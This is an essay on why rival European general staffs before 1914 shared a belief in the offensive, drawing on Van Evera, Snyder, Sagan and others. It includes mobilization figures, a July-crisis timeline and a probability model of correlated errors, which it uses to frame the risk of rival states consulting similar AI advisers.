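# Shared doctrinal errors among rival general staffs before 1914, and what they suggest about shared AI advice

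## General staffs, mobilization and the outbreak of war in 1914

In the decades before the First World War, the armies of Europe's rival great powers came to share similar beliefs about how to fight. Most of their officers taught that attacking was the best way to win and that mobilizing a few days before the enemy could decide a campaign. Many also expected, or at least hoped, that a war between great powers would be short. The war that began in August 1914 lasted more than four years. For most of that time, entrenched defenders on the Western Front in France and Belgium stopped attack after attack, with enormous losses on both sides. Historians and political scientists still disagree about how mistaken the pre-war beliefs were and whether they helped cause the war.

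The case also interests people who worry about AI advisers, meaning language models that give assessments or options to the officials or officers who make the decisions. If rival states consult similar models, both may misread a crisis in the same way, and neither would be in a position to notice the other's mistake. States have not been taking such advice for long, so these people look to older cases in which rivals seem to have made the same mistake.

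### What a general staff did

A general staff is the permanent body of trained officers that plans a country's wars in peacetime and helps direct its armies in war. Armies had always needed people to arrange food, transport and maps. In the nineteenth century, according to Seligmann (2019), in *Pre-war Military Planning*, they also gained institutions whose officers studied the nature of war, measured the strength and intentions of likely enemies, and planned campaigns against them. The Prussian Great General Staff, under Helmuth von Moltke the elder, led this change. Other armies gave careful planning much of the credit for Prussia's victories in the three wars that unified Germany, and they adopted the Prussian approach. By 1914 the chiefs of these staffs were powerful men. They included Moltke's nephew, Helmuth von Moltke the younger, in Germany, Joseph Joffre in France and Franz Conrad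 von Hötzendorf in Austria-Hungary.

General staffs had limited power, as the German case shows. The German General Staff drew up the deployment and operations plans, gathered information on foreign armies and evaluated past wars. But Stein (2021) explains in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that it held the weakest position in the military hierarchy in peacetime. The Prussian War Ministry, which followed the chancellor's lead, decided how the army was organized and armed. Chiefs of staff asked for a preventive war, meaning a war started because the balance of power is expected to worsen, on several occasions. The elder Moltke did so in 1875 and 1887, and Alfred von Schlieffen did so in 1905. The politicians refused each time, and Stein thinks Schlieffen probably lost his job because of the request.

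The German general staff advised on war but had no authority to declare it. Its influence came mainly through its war plan, which narrowed the choices of the political leaders who had that authority. They approved the operations planning and left its substance to the soldiers. In 1913 the younger Moltke dropped the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east, and after that Germany had no prepared way to fight Russia without attacking France first.

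Russian planners worked with the same kinds of quantities but disagreed on strategy. Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, lists the main ones as the space available, the time a general mobilization would take, and the number of troops they could gather on each front. Their debate ended in 1912 with a compromise between supporters of defensive and offensive strategies.

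### Mobilization and concentration

The large continental armies of 1914 relied on conscripts, and in peacetime they were largely training organizations. Young men served for two or three years, then went home but could be recalled as reservists for years afterwards. The officers, sergeants and current conscripts formed a framework that reservists would fill out in war.

Mobilization means calling up reservists, equipping them and bringing units to war strength. The restrictions that the French cabinet imposed on 30 July 1914 show roughly what it required. Ministers let covering troops take up positions near the German frontier but forbade the army to use trains, call up reservists or requisition horses and vehicles (Martel, 2014, *The month that changed the world*). This displeased Joffre, who was left with only his peacetime army, moving on foot.

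France and Russia had agreed in the 1890s that France would field 1.3 million men against Germany, and Russia 700,000 or 800,000. In 1914, Austria-Hungary planned to move two million soldiers.

Armies then had to move their mobilized units, mainly by rail, to starting positions at the frontier, a step called concentration. A regiment could be complete in its home town within days and still be hundreds of kilometres from any enemy, so railway capacity determined how fast an army could concentrate. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, reports that the four lines to the Austro-Hungarian regions bordering Serbia could together carry 112 troop and supply trains a day, while Russia could send 260 trains a day to its deployment zones. The Austro-Hungarian figure averages about one train every 51 minutes on each line.

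Russia needed a month or more to mobilize and concentrate its forces, at least twice as long as Germany or Austria-Hungary. Those two powers had 32 rail connections to the Russian borders, against 13 on the Russian side, according to *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014), an entry in the international First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online.

These limits explain why staffs planned the first weeks in such detail. A line could carry only so many trains a day, so each train given to one corps was unavailable to another. A corps could not fight if its infantry arrived before its guns, or its horses before their fodder. An early train blocked the platform for the one that was due, and empty wagons had to return for the next load. Staffs therefore had to decide, long before any crisis, which unit would board where, at what hour and in what order.

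The German staff's plans ran on a yearly cycle that began each April and included a review of the military timetable. Twenty-six military line commanders made sure that the railways would carry out the plans correctly. *Railroads Mobilization* describes the ideal line commander as a General Staff officer who had served in the railway department, with a senior civilian railway official as second in command.

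The plans quickly became less detailed after the opening moves. Schlieffen's 1905 memorandum set a destination for each day of the march into France, but neither he nor anyone else worked out its second part, the campaign against Russia. Historians disagree about how far these timetables constrained governments.

### The alliances and the five weeks from 28 June

Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance. On the opposing side, the French and Russian general staffs signed a military convention in 1892, which became a full alliance in January 1894. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and contemporaries called the resulting group the Triple Entente.

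The two groups differed in how firmly they bound their members. Britain had made no formal promise to fight, while France and Russia had promised to mobilize all their forces immediately and simultaneously, without further consultation, if any member of the Triple Alliance mobilized. Kronenbitter (2019), in *Alliance System 1914*, argues that the danger came from doubt about allies rather than from commitments automatically triggering one another. Because leaders could not be sure that their allies would stand by them, they took larger risks to hold their own group together.

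The table below mostly follows Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in 1914-1918-Online. The stages of Russian mobilization come from *The Cult of the Offensive*, by the political scientist Van Evera (1984). For the last days, the table also draws on Rickard's *31 July 1914* (2007) and The Long, Long Trail's *Timeline of August 1914*.

| Date in 1914 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo |
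| 5 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary unconditional support (the "blank cheque") |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum, on terms it expects Serbia to refuse |
| 25–26 July | Serbia accepts most of the terms; Austria-Hungary breaks off relations; Russia orders preliminary mobilization measures |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29–30 July | Russia orders partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, then general mobilization |
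| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization; Germany proclaims a "state of danger of war"; Italy decides to stay neutral |
| 1 August | France and Germany order mobilization; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | German troops enter Luxembourg |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany at 11 p.m. |

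The crisis accelerated sharply towards the end. For almost four weeks it mainly involved Vienna and Berlin, which hid their plans from the other governments. Then Russia issued its decree for general mobilization at 5 p.m. on 30 July, and the Kaiser signed the German order at 5 p.m. on 1 August. Martel shows that the French and German orders came within about an hour of each other, since the French government had set 4 p.m. that day for sending out its mobilization notices.

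### The "cult of the offensive"

The term "cult of the offensive", for the pre-1914 belief that attacking was superior to defending, comes mostly from later critics. Joffre, who headed the French general staff when war broke out, was one of the first to use it. In his 1932 memoirs he wrote of "le culte de l'offensive" and of a "mystique" that he thought somewhat unreasoning, but Van Evera quotes him as declaring in 1912 that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive".

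The phrase "cult of the offensive" became established in political science through the summer 1984 issue of *International Security*, which published Van Evera's article and another by Jack Snyder on the cult and civil-military relations. Both men also had the Cold War in mind. Snyder's title paired 1914 with 1984, and Van Evera ended with implications for American policy. Scholars have therefore used the idea as a warning to later governments from early on, which is a reason for some care in using it that way again.

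Van Evera argued that armies glorified the attack, that civilians too assumed attackers had the advantage, and that these beliefs were a principal cause of the war. His argument rests on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it, given the weapons and transport of the time. Leaders who think conquest is easy expect to lose little by expanding and see every neighbour as dangerous. A small lead in readiness seems to promise a large gain in territory, so they are more tempted to start a pre-emptive war, one begun because they think it better to move first than to let the enemy do so. Preventive war also becomes more attractive, because even a modest shift in the balance of forces threatens disaster later. These effects can arise even if conquest is actually hard, as long as leaders believe it is easy. Van Evera acknowledged that the evidence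 for motives in July 1914 is thin, and that he had to infer them partly from the actors' earlier beliefs and from circumstances.

Historians dispute both the word "cult" and the causal claim. Stein accepts the phrase, and he finds no disagreement among German military leaders about the need for a strong offensive. But the officers he describes took the new weapons into account. They studied the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, bought more heavy artillery and revised their infantry regulations. He reads their stress on morale as a response to the uncertainties of mechanized war, while critics have seen it as a refusal to face that kind of war. The officers also disagreed about how long a war would last, and the younger Moltke came to expect a long one. Their belief in the offensive therefore looks more like a widely shared conclusion than an unexamined faith, though it could still have been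 wrong.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, raised a different objection in *International Security* in 1986. He argued that the staffs planned to attack because their governments' commitments required it. France, for instance, could not help Russia against Germany by staying behind its own fortresses. On this view, the staffs had similar doctrines because their governments had similar obligations, and understanding the machine gun better would not have changed those doctrines much.

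Mombauer reports that historians have reached no consensus on the war's origins, but she judges that leaders in Vienna and Berlin deliberately used the assassination to trigger a war they thought unavoidable in the long run. German generals had assured the politicians that Germany had a good chance of winning. If she is right, offensive doctrine may have made the war look more winnable than it was, but it does not explain why these leaders wanted to risk it.

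### Correlated misjudgment

Correlated misjudgment means that two or more decision-makers err in the same way more often than independent error would produce. A little probability makes the idea exact. Suppose two advisers, one in each of two rival states, answer the same yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack would succeed, and each is wrong with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, both are wrong with probability *p*². Now let *r* be the correlation between their errors, from 0 for no linkage to 1 for advisers who are always wrong together. By the definition of correlation,

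*r* = (probability that both err − *p*²) / *p*(1 − *p*),

and rearranging gives

probability that both err = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*).

If two advisers are each wrong one time in five (*p* = 0.2) and their errors are independent, both are wrong 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.6, the probability that both are wrong rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6%, which is more than three times as high.

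| Outcome when *p* = 0.2 | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | 4% | 13.6% | 20% |
| Exactly one wrong | 32% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Neither wrong | 64% | 73.6% | 80% |

Each adviser is still wrong 20% of the time in every column, and both are right together more often. But the middle row shows fewer cases in which one side sees what the other has missed. The chance that one adviser is wrong when the other is rises from 20% to 68%.

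Whether that is dangerous depends on the mistake. Two states may each feel pressed to move first if both overrate the attack, but may be content to wait if both overrate the defence. The formula also does not show what causes a correlation. Advisers may copy one another, learn from the same evidence, or face the same pressures from their governments.

Nobody can calculate *r*, the correlation between the staffs' errors, for 1914, because measuring how often errors coincide requires many judgments, and there was only one war and a handful of staffs. The members of those staffs had also studied many of the same battles and worked in institutions built on the same Prussian model.

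## Why rival armies came to hold similar doctrines

The Prussian model is the most visible reason why rival armies had similar doctrines, or accepted teachings on how to fight wars and battles. There were probably other reasons too. Armies watched and imitated their rivals, officers in every country had similar professional interests, and governments gave their staffs similar strategic problems.

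It matters which of these causes had the most influence, because two plans to attack can look identical from outside even when only one rests on a mistake. One staff may overrate attacking, while another may understand the odds perfectly well but have no better option because its ally will otherwise collapse.

### The Prussian model and its readers

Prussia had beaten two great powers, France and Austria-Hungary, and both copied it. Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*, describes an intense French debate in the 1870s that ended with a decision to adopt Germany's conscript army and its staff system, which seemed the only one able to handle so many active and reserve troops. The French had a model of their own in the mass armies of the Revolution, but Germany then stood for modernity and strength, and they feared that it would overwhelm them again. They founded a staff college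 in 1880, and the army's leading thinkers looked for a doctrine in the history of Napoleon's and Prussia's wars.

In Vienna, Conrad's predecessor Friedrich von Beck built up a general staff on the Prussian model. It had 669 officers by 1911, according to Kronenbitter's *Pre-war Military Planning (Austria-Hungary)* (2016). Most had graduated from a highly competitive war school that concentrated on tactics and operations.

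Officers in different countries also read the same things. Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984*, points out that staffs drew on a limited stock of source material, so officers in several armies read doctrine written for one. Anyone could buy much of this material. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi argued in print that attacking was superior to defending, and by 1914 a New York publisher was selling his book in English as *How Germany Makes War*.

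Belgium was a small neutral state with no ally to rescue and no prospect of conquering anyone, yet Van Evera found that some of its officers, under French influence, wanted an offensive strategy. One of their arguments was that "to ensure against our being ignored it was essential that we should attack". Nothing in Belgium's position was a reason to attack, so the idea most likely came from French teaching.

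However, the dates don't fit a simple spread of doctrine from Prussia. France copied the German system in the 1870s, but its war plans stayed defensive through the 1880s. From 1890 to 1909, as Cosson explains, French planners meant to hold a large central reserve and counter-attack once the enemy had moved. Theories of all-out attack gained ground in the French high command only between 1906 and 1911. Russia still had a defensive plan in 1910. If copying Prussian institutions did lead to the cult of the offensive, it did so only after about thirty years.

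The elder Moltke, who made the Prussian staff famous, put little faith in the offensive. Snyder reports that by the 1890s Moltke believed the defender had the advantage in combat, and that in 1890 he proposed dividing the German army equally between the western and eastern fronts. He also rejected the idea that a staff could plan a whole campaign in advance. An army that copied his views faithfully might have adopted quite a cautious plan.

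The copying armies did share a method of planning and a set of examples with Prussia, and the examples may have mattered more. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, suggest that soldiers and politicians judge the strength of attack largely by the last major war they remember. European wars before 1914 had often been short and decisive, and most people expected offensives to succeed again. These wars were also a common source of doctrine, since officers in every country were generalizing from the same few campaigns.

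### Watching and imitating rivals

In 1909 Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, observed that Russia's likely enemies were preparing their armies to strike "rapid and decisive blows". He added, as Van Evera quotes him, "We also must follow this example."

Sukhomlinov may have meant that the German and Austrian staffs were competent and Russia should learn from them, or that an army facing a fast enemy has to be fast itself, which is true whether or not the enemy's plan is wise. The remark is also a poor guide to what Russia did next. The mobilization schedule of 1910, which Sergeev describes, was defensive and assembled the armies well back from the frontier. Sukhomlinov supported its reasoning, arguing that modernizing the frontier forts would cost too much.

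Snyder's account of imitation allows for two ways that one army's doctrine could influence another's. Armies copy those they respect, assuming that a good army has good reasons for what it does. One state's offensive preparations also make war seem more likely, and governments that expect war listen more to their generals. An aggressive plan in Berlin could therefore give more influence to officers in Paris who did not admire Germany.

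Allies passed each other information as well as ideas. In spring 1911 the Russian staff expected Germany to have 25 divisions on the eastern front at the start of a war. Three years later, using French intelligence, it put the figure anywhere between 16 and 25. Germany met the Russian attack on East Prussia with 15 infantry divisions and one cavalry division. Rivals and allies who exchange information can share good judgments as easily as bad ones. Sukhomlinov recalled a 1912 conversation in which he and Joffre correctly concluded that Germany would try to defeat France first and then turn on Russia.

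Many officers would have denied imitating anyone. Cosson finds that the French enthusiasm for all-out attack came with a sudden contempt for the German army. French theorists thought the German method of outflanking the enemy was mechanical. They preferred to engage the enemy first, then have the commander choose a weak point and attack it with a concentrated force. They credited this approach to Napoleon and to the natural boldness of the French soldier.

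Van Evera quotes the French president, Armand Fallières, as announcing that "the offensive alone is suited to the temperament of French soldiers". A British general, W. G. Knox, wrote shortly before the war that "the defensive is never an acceptable role to the Briton". Each man attributed the preference for attack to his own nation's character, though officers across the Channel shared it. People who explain a belief this way are unlikely to ask whether they got it from the same source as everyone else.

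### Why attacking suits an army

Jack Snyder explained the similarity without assuming that armies copied one another. He noted that entrenchment, accurate firepower and railways inside the defender's territory all favoured defence, yet the continental powers opened the war with attacks, which failed and did them great strategic harm. In *The Ideology of the Offensive*, he concluded that doctrine may depend more on an army's needs as an organization than on the weapons of the day.

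His article describes those needs. Officers spend their careers preparing for war, so they tend to expect one, and if war is coming anyway, it seems prudent to fight while the odds are good. Attackers also choose the time and place, so their staff can plan its moves beforehand, while defenders have to improvise. Diplomats and ministers have less to do once an offensive has started. Generals who promise a quick, easy victory can also expect more prestige and public support than those who promise a long siege.

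These motives would exist in any professional army, so they can't by themselves explain why France and Russia changed their plans when they did. Snyder argued that armies always lean towards the attack and that civilian leaders normally restrain them. Before 1914 that restraint failed in several countries, for different reasons.

In Germany, hardly anyone outside the general staff had a say in its plans. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow deferred to Schlieffen as soon as he learned that the army intended to march through neutral Belgium. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, later raised the matter again but dropped it after a memorandum from the younger Moltke. Inside the staff, Schlieffen's appointment in 1891 ended serious consideration of the elder Moltke's more defensive plan.

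Snyder's most telling evidence comes from war games. Around 1900, the German staff's own games had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack. In 1912, after Austria-Hungary complained about how little help it would get against Russia, the staff ran a game with a full-scale offensive in the east. This time the French broke through in Alsace-Lorraine. But the organizers had added Belgian and Dutch troops to the attacking side and cut the German defenders to an unrealistically low number, so the game could hardly have shown that defence would work.

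French officers and politicians disagreed about what sort of army a republic should have. Many officers were monarchists or Bonapartists, and republican politicians, who feared a coup, wanted shorter service and more use of reservists. Both sides accepted that only disciplined, long-serving troops could carry out an attack. Officers who wanted to preserve the professional army therefore had a reason to insist that only attacks win wars.

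The two sides compromised until the Dreyfus affair destroyed the trust between them. The affair was a long scandal over an officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of treason in 1894. A new war minister, Louis André, appointed commanders for their politics and gave reservists a larger part in the war plans, and a law of 1905 cut military service to two years. Officers around Colonel Louis de Grandmaison responded by reviving an older theory of relentless attack. When General Victor Michel proposed in 1911 to defend the Belgian border with the help of reservists, Joffre and other senior officers used Grandmaison's ideas to discredit him. Joffre replaced Michel, and three-year service returned in 1913.

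Cosson treats the new theories mainly as training methods. Officers now had to prepare a more mixed intake of conscripts in less time, and they could teach a bayonet charge quickly. They found the modern alternative, which relied on each soldier's initiative, complicated and a threat to their authority. In this account officers used the attack to cope with shorter service, whereas in Snyder's they preached it to get longer service. The two accounts could be true of different officers, and in neither did the doctrine come mainly from a calculation of what would happen on the battlefield.

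In Russia, nobody settled disputes between generals. Yuri Danilov, on the central staff, wanted to attack Germany in East Prussia, while Mikhail Alekseev, of the Kiev military district, wanted to attack Austria-Hungary. Both had powerful supporters. The compromise of 1912 gave each man his offensive, and Snyder argues that neither offensive had enough troops.

Danilov doubted that the Russian army could stand up to Germany without major French help, and he wanted to attack mainly so that France would survive to provide it. Alekseev, by contrast, thought that Russia could easily beat the Austrians and then carry on against Germany. Snyder credits Danilov with the defensive plan of 1910, but Sergeev lists him among its leading critics. If Snyder is right, Danilov moved from defence to attack in about two years without becoming any more optimistic.

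### Sagan's reply and Snyder's answer

In *1914 Revisited*, Sagan (1986) objected that Snyder and Van Evera had left out the alliance commitments that called for offensive plans, of which France's duty to Russia was only one. He did not deny that armies have interests of their own. Russia could protect Serbia only by attacking Austria-Hungary, and Germany could protect Austria-Hungary only by attacking Russia. A government with an exposed ally therefore needs an army that can attack, even if all its aims are defensive, just as a government that wants more territory does.

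He also thought the critics had exaggerated how hopeless the attacks were. The useful question, in his view, is how large a superiority an attacker needed to win a particular battle. That varied from place to place, so it's misleading to ask whether attack or defence "had the advantage" in 1914. French prospects in Lorraine were poor, but the German plan avoided the main French fortresses and brought the army close to Paris. The planners were also exploiting particular opportunities, such as Russia's slow mobilization and the chance to capture the Belgian railway junction at Liège intact with a quick attack.

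Sagan accepted that defensive doctrines would have greatly reduced the temptation to strike first. But he thought they would have had a serious drawback, because states unable to attack could not have deterred attacks on their allies. His example was France in 1938 and 1939, when a defensive strategy left it unable to help its allies in eastern Europe against Hitler.

Some of the evidence supports him. According to Cosson, the French government and general staff agreed between 1911 and 1913 that France and Russia must attack Germany together. Soldiers and ministers rarely agreed like this, and their quarrel does not easily explain it. Civilians sometimes pushed harder than generals. During the Balkan crisis of late 1912, the French war minister, Alexandre Millerand, reproached the Russian military attaché in Paris for Russia's weak response to Austrian military measures. Historians of Russia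 have a similar argument. Sergeev says Russian scholars emphasize their government's loyalty to its allies, while British and American scholars emphasize backwardness and rivalry at the top.

Snyder and Sagan debated the point in letters to *International Security* that winter. Snyder gave a fuller answer in the 1990 article he wrote with Thomas Christensen. They reversed Sagan's explanation, arguing that the belief in attack had made the alliances so demanding.

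Their reasoning starts from two ways allies can behave. In "chain-ganging", states tie themselves so closely to an ally that it can drag them into war, like prisoners on a single chain. In "buck-passing", they leave the fighting to someone else for as long as they can. States choose between the two based on how quickly they think an enemy could conquer the ally. If they expect it to fall within weeks, they must help at once with everything they have, but if they expect a slow war, they can safely wait while the others wear each other down.

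Christensen and Snyder tested this by comparing 1914 with 1938–39. Germany was again trying to overturn the balance among the same leading powers, and Czechoslovakia mattered at least as much to that balance as Austria-Hungary had. But Britain, France and the Soviet Union each tried to leave the fight against Germany to someone else. They argue this was mainly because people who remembered the trenches now expected attacks to fail. They concluded that having an exposed ally doesn't by itself make an army attack, whereas Sagan used the same years to show the drawbacks of a defensive doctrine.

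The comparison has an obvious weakness, since it covers only two cases and much besides military opinion had changed between them. Christensen and Snyder consider several rival explanations, including the greater dread of casualties after 1918, and reject them with varying amounts of evidence. The argument is stronger when applied to one country at a time.

Snyder's case is strongest for Germany. The elder Moltke had thought Germany could support Austria-Hungary with a limited attack on Russia while standing on the defensive against France. The alliance therefore did not require an invasion of France. Schlieffen rejected that scheme because he believed the French would easily break through the German defences, although his staff's earlier war games had contradicted this.

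Sagan's case is strongest for Russia. Once Germany had decided to send most of its army west, Russia had to either attack early or risk losing its main ally. Danilov's reasoning fits this exactly. The case is less clear for France. If Joffre expected the main German attack to fall on France, he had little need to attack to relieve Russia. But he did need Russia to attack promptly, and a promise to do the same was probably part of what France had to offer in return.

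If this is right, one staff's misjudgment helped create real problems for the others. Germany's plan rested partly on an exaggerated fear of the French army, and that plan gave Russia sound reasons to prepare an offensive.

Later research has also made Schlieffen look less like a man with a fixed idea. Copies of German planning papers became available after the Cold War, too late for either side of the 1980s debate to use. Seligmann reports that historians such as Terence Holmes and Robert Foley have used them to show that Schlieffen tried out many different operations. His 1905 scheme for sending almost the whole army against France took advantage of Russia's defeat by Japan, which he could not have foreseen in the 1890s. Christensen and Snyder had already warned that it was "too simple" to say his strategy rested on a mistaken belief in offensive advantage. Schlieffen knew that firepower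 helped entrenched troops, but he thought he could go round them.

Snyder's position moved closer to Sagan's. The 1990 article leaves open whether the belief in attack came from uncontrolled armies or from memories of earlier wars. By 2014 he was combining fears about allies with domestic politics to explain why every great power saw 1914 as a good time to fight, according to *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, a notice from Columbia University's institute of war and peace studies.

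### How the armies compared

The table below draws on Snyder, Cosson, Sergeev, Kronenbitter, Seligmann and Van Evera. The gradings are rough.

| Army | Strength of the offensive belief by 1914 | What encouraged it | What cut against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Strong and long established | Little civilian control; the prospect of war on two fronts; Russia's slow mobilization | The elder Moltke's defensive scheme; respect for modern firepower |
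| France | Strong, but recent and still disputed | Quarrels over length of service; the need for a prompt Russian attack | A long tradition of planning to counter-attack; more pragmatic officers such as Philippe Pétain |
| Russia | Moderate | Recovery after 1905; obligations to France; two rival commands that each wanted an offensive | Pessimism about fighting Germany; a defensive plan as late as 1910 |
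| Austria-Hungary | Very strong, especially in Conrad | Conrad's teaching and his influence over promotions; the task of tying down the Russians for Germany | Inferior numbers; several possible fronts |
| Britain | Strong in what officers wrote, weaker in the war plan | Faith in morale; the army's wish for a role on the Continent | A small army with the task of helping France to hold |

Austria-Hungary is the hardest case to explain by circumstances alone. Kronenbitter judges that it had the worst strategic position of any great power, and its planners reasonably feared that Russia would outnumber them by two to one. Heavy casualties were more dangerous for this army than for most. Conrad still planned to attack. He had accepted that his forces must pin down the Russians while Germany dealt with France, and he was convinced that a weaker army could win only by seizing the initiative. The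 first reason was a duty to an ally and the second a belief about war. Both led to the same plan, so his decision doesn't show which mattered more.

Conrad's case also shows how a belief can become uniform within an army. He made promotion depend on applying his ideas successfully in manoeuvres. An officer who doubted them had a strong incentive to keep quiet, and might reach a senior command without anyone learning of his doubts.

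Britain differed in the opposite way. Its officers praised the attack as warmly as anyone, and General R. C. B. Haking wrote that it would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". But as Seligmann describes, the general staff proposed sending troops to France to help stop a German advance, and nobody spelled out how this would win the war. An army's language about fighting was not always a good guide to its strategy, and a historian who collected only quotations would make the five armies look more alike than they were.

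### Matching errors and matching policies

One way to separate a shared error from a shared policy is to ask whether each staff would have changed its plan if it had known the true odds. If so, it was acting on an error. Staffs that would have kept their plans had matching policies and perhaps made no error at all.

If officers in several countries learn from the same textbooks and the same few victories, anything misleading in that material will lead them all into the same errors. The Belgian officers are probably the clearest example. Copying the Prussian form of organization was less dangerous in this respect, since French and Russian planners could still reach defensive conclusions for years afterwards.

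Imitation also passes errors on, and it makes them harder to detect. A general who sees four other armies preparing to attack may think that four expert staffs have checked the idea. If they have been copying one another, they have checked it fewer times than that. A standard formula for correlated opinions gives a sense of the size of the effect. When *n* equally reliable advisers have errors with correlation *r* between each pair, averaging their estimates is as informative as averaging those of

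*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent advisers. For five advisers and *r* = 0.6, this is 5 / 3.4, or about one and a half. Even a moderate correlation would have made the agreement of five staffs much weaker evidence than it looked.

Professional interests can lead people who have never met or read each other to make the same errors. These interests don't always produce false beliefs, since an officer might praise the attack to win a budget argument while privately doubting it. The German war games suggest a worse problem than insincerity, because the officers who ran them protected the existing plan from a fair test. Such errors tend to last because the people with a motive to believe them also produce the evidence.

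The most direct cause of matching policies is a similar strategic problem. Danilov already had a low opinion of Russia's chances, so being told how strong the defence was would not have changed his mind about helping France. His plan resembled those of more confident generals only because he faced a similar dilemma.

But a staff that needs something to be possible may gradually persuade itself that it is. Snyder titled one of his two chapters on Germany "The 'Necessary' Is Possible". Early versions of Schlieffen's plan recorded serious doubts, and Snyder found that these dropped out of later drafts although nobody had resolved them. Something similar may have happened to Danilov. He thought that only a rapid victory over Germany could prevent the fall of France, and Snyder suggests that this is why he accepted a risky advance into East Prussia by two separate forces, which the Germans defeated.

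## The argument for attacking and the arithmetic behind it

Officers who needed attacks to succeed could also point to arguments that they would. Some were about soldiers' nerves, some were about the advantage of choosing where to fight, and one was a short calculation. The arguments varied in quality, and those who made the best ones conceded a good deal to the defence.

### Morale

Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918, had set out the case for morale in lectures at the French staff college when he was a lieutenant-colonel. In *The Principles of War*, the English edition of those lectures, Foch (1920) complained that earlier teachers had treated war as an equation, with the result a function of many variables, *f*(*a*, *b*, *c*, … *k*, *l*, *m*). Nobody can measure courage or leadership, so they had assumed that these were equal on both sides and dropped them, leaving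 *f*(*k*, *l*, *m*), a function of things like weapons, supplies, ground and numbers. Their students concluded that the better-armed army in the better position should win.

Foch thought this missed how battles end. Armies rarely fight to the last man, because the soldiers on one side usually lose heart and stop first. He therefore called defeat a "purely moral result", meaning a matter of morale.

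One of his examples was the Alma, a French victory over the Russians in the Crimea in 1854. He told his students that if an army replayed the battle on manoeuvres, the umpires would award it to the Russians because the heights were so steep. He concluded that troops can storm any ground unless watchful men defend it with rifle fire. That is true, but it shows that steep ground alone does not protect a position. It gives little reason to expect an attack to succeed against alert defenders with rifles.

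The war of 1870 gave him a better example. The French relied on a new rifle, waited in strong positions for the Prussians to attack, and lost. The introduction to *Battle Studies*, a book by the French officer Charles Ardant du Picq, says he foresaw something similar, that the enemy's energy would make up for its mistakes because the French would be passive. It also credits du Picq with helping to shape Foch's generation.

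But Theatrum Belli's *Août 1914*, an essay on French doctrine based on the papers of General Édouard de Castelnau, points to obsolete artillery in 1870 and a botched mobilization that left units short of men. Either could explain the defeat at least as well as a lack of spirit.

British officers wrote in similar terms. Van Evera cites the Field Service Regulations of 1909 and a Colonel Kiggell for the claims that modern conditions had "enormously increased the value of moral quality" and that moral attributes were "the primary causes of all great success". He also quotes a French captain, Georges Gilbert, who believed attacking "doubles the energy of the troops". On this view, an army could raise its morale by choosing to attack.

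Morale matters in battle, but an advantage in morale is relative. If French, German and British officers all expect their own men to have the stronger will, some of them must be wrong. And if attacking doubles a soldier's energy, neither army gains an advantage when both attack.

### Initiative, and Bernhardi's distinction

The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi made a more careful case for attacking. He started from a problem that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had left to his successors. In *Offence and Defence*, a chapter of *On War*, Clausewitz concluded that defence was in itself the stronger form of war, because the defender has the help of the ground and profits from every delay caused by the attacker's fear, laziness or bad judgment. But he added that defence has only a negative aim, so an army should give it up once it is strong enough to pursue a positive one.

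Bernhardi accepted that "the defense as a form of fighting is stronger than the attack" (quoted in Van Evera), but held that attacking was a much better way to conduct a war as a whole.

Bernhardi was almost as blunt about the defender's advantages as any later critic. A defender can measure distances in front of his position beforehand and fire calmly with his sights set correctly, while an attacker has to guess the range again each time he moves. Flatter-shooting rifles endanger both the attacking line and the reserves coming up behind it. Bernhardi considered machine guns essentially defensive weapons. He thought digging in was useful to the defender but helped the attacker very little, because it halted his advance.

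He made an exception for artillery. The defender's infantry has to hold a position from which it can see and shoot, so the attacker's guns can shell it from behind a hill. The defender's guns have to hit moving targets, and in the last stage of an assault they usually have to come into the open to do it.

His case for attacking in war as a whole rested mainly on initiative. An attacker knows where he means to strike, so he can gather his best troops there and go round a flank, while the defender has to spread his forces until he finds out what is happening.

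Suppose 100,000 defenders hold five sectors, with 20,000 men in each. An attacker with 90,000 men can leave 10,000 opposite each of four sectors and send the remaining 50,000 against the fifth. His army is smaller overall, but in the fifth sector he outnumbers the defenders by five to two. The appeal to Bernhardi is easy to see, since he expected Germany to face larger enemies.

This plan depends on defence being strong, since 10,000 men must hold off 20,000 in each of the other sectors. It also depends on the attacker breaking through before the defender moves reserves to the threatened sector. Bernhardi believed that bigger armies made this easier, because a bigger defending army would take longer to shift its reserves or face a new direction.

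Van Evera calls that logic forced, which seems slightly harsh. Large armies are slow on both sides, but the attacker can do much of his moving before the defender knows about it. After the first success, however, the defender's reserves can arrive by train, while the attacker's men must advance on foot from their own railheads. The argument also depends on there being a flank to go round. Bernhardi thought purely frontal battles were rare, and if he was wrong, most of the advantage he claimed for the attack would disappear.

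Bernhardi argued that the offensive was superior, but he ended by warning that attacking had become far harder than ever before. An attack now required a very considerable superiority at the chosen place, which strategy had to provide.

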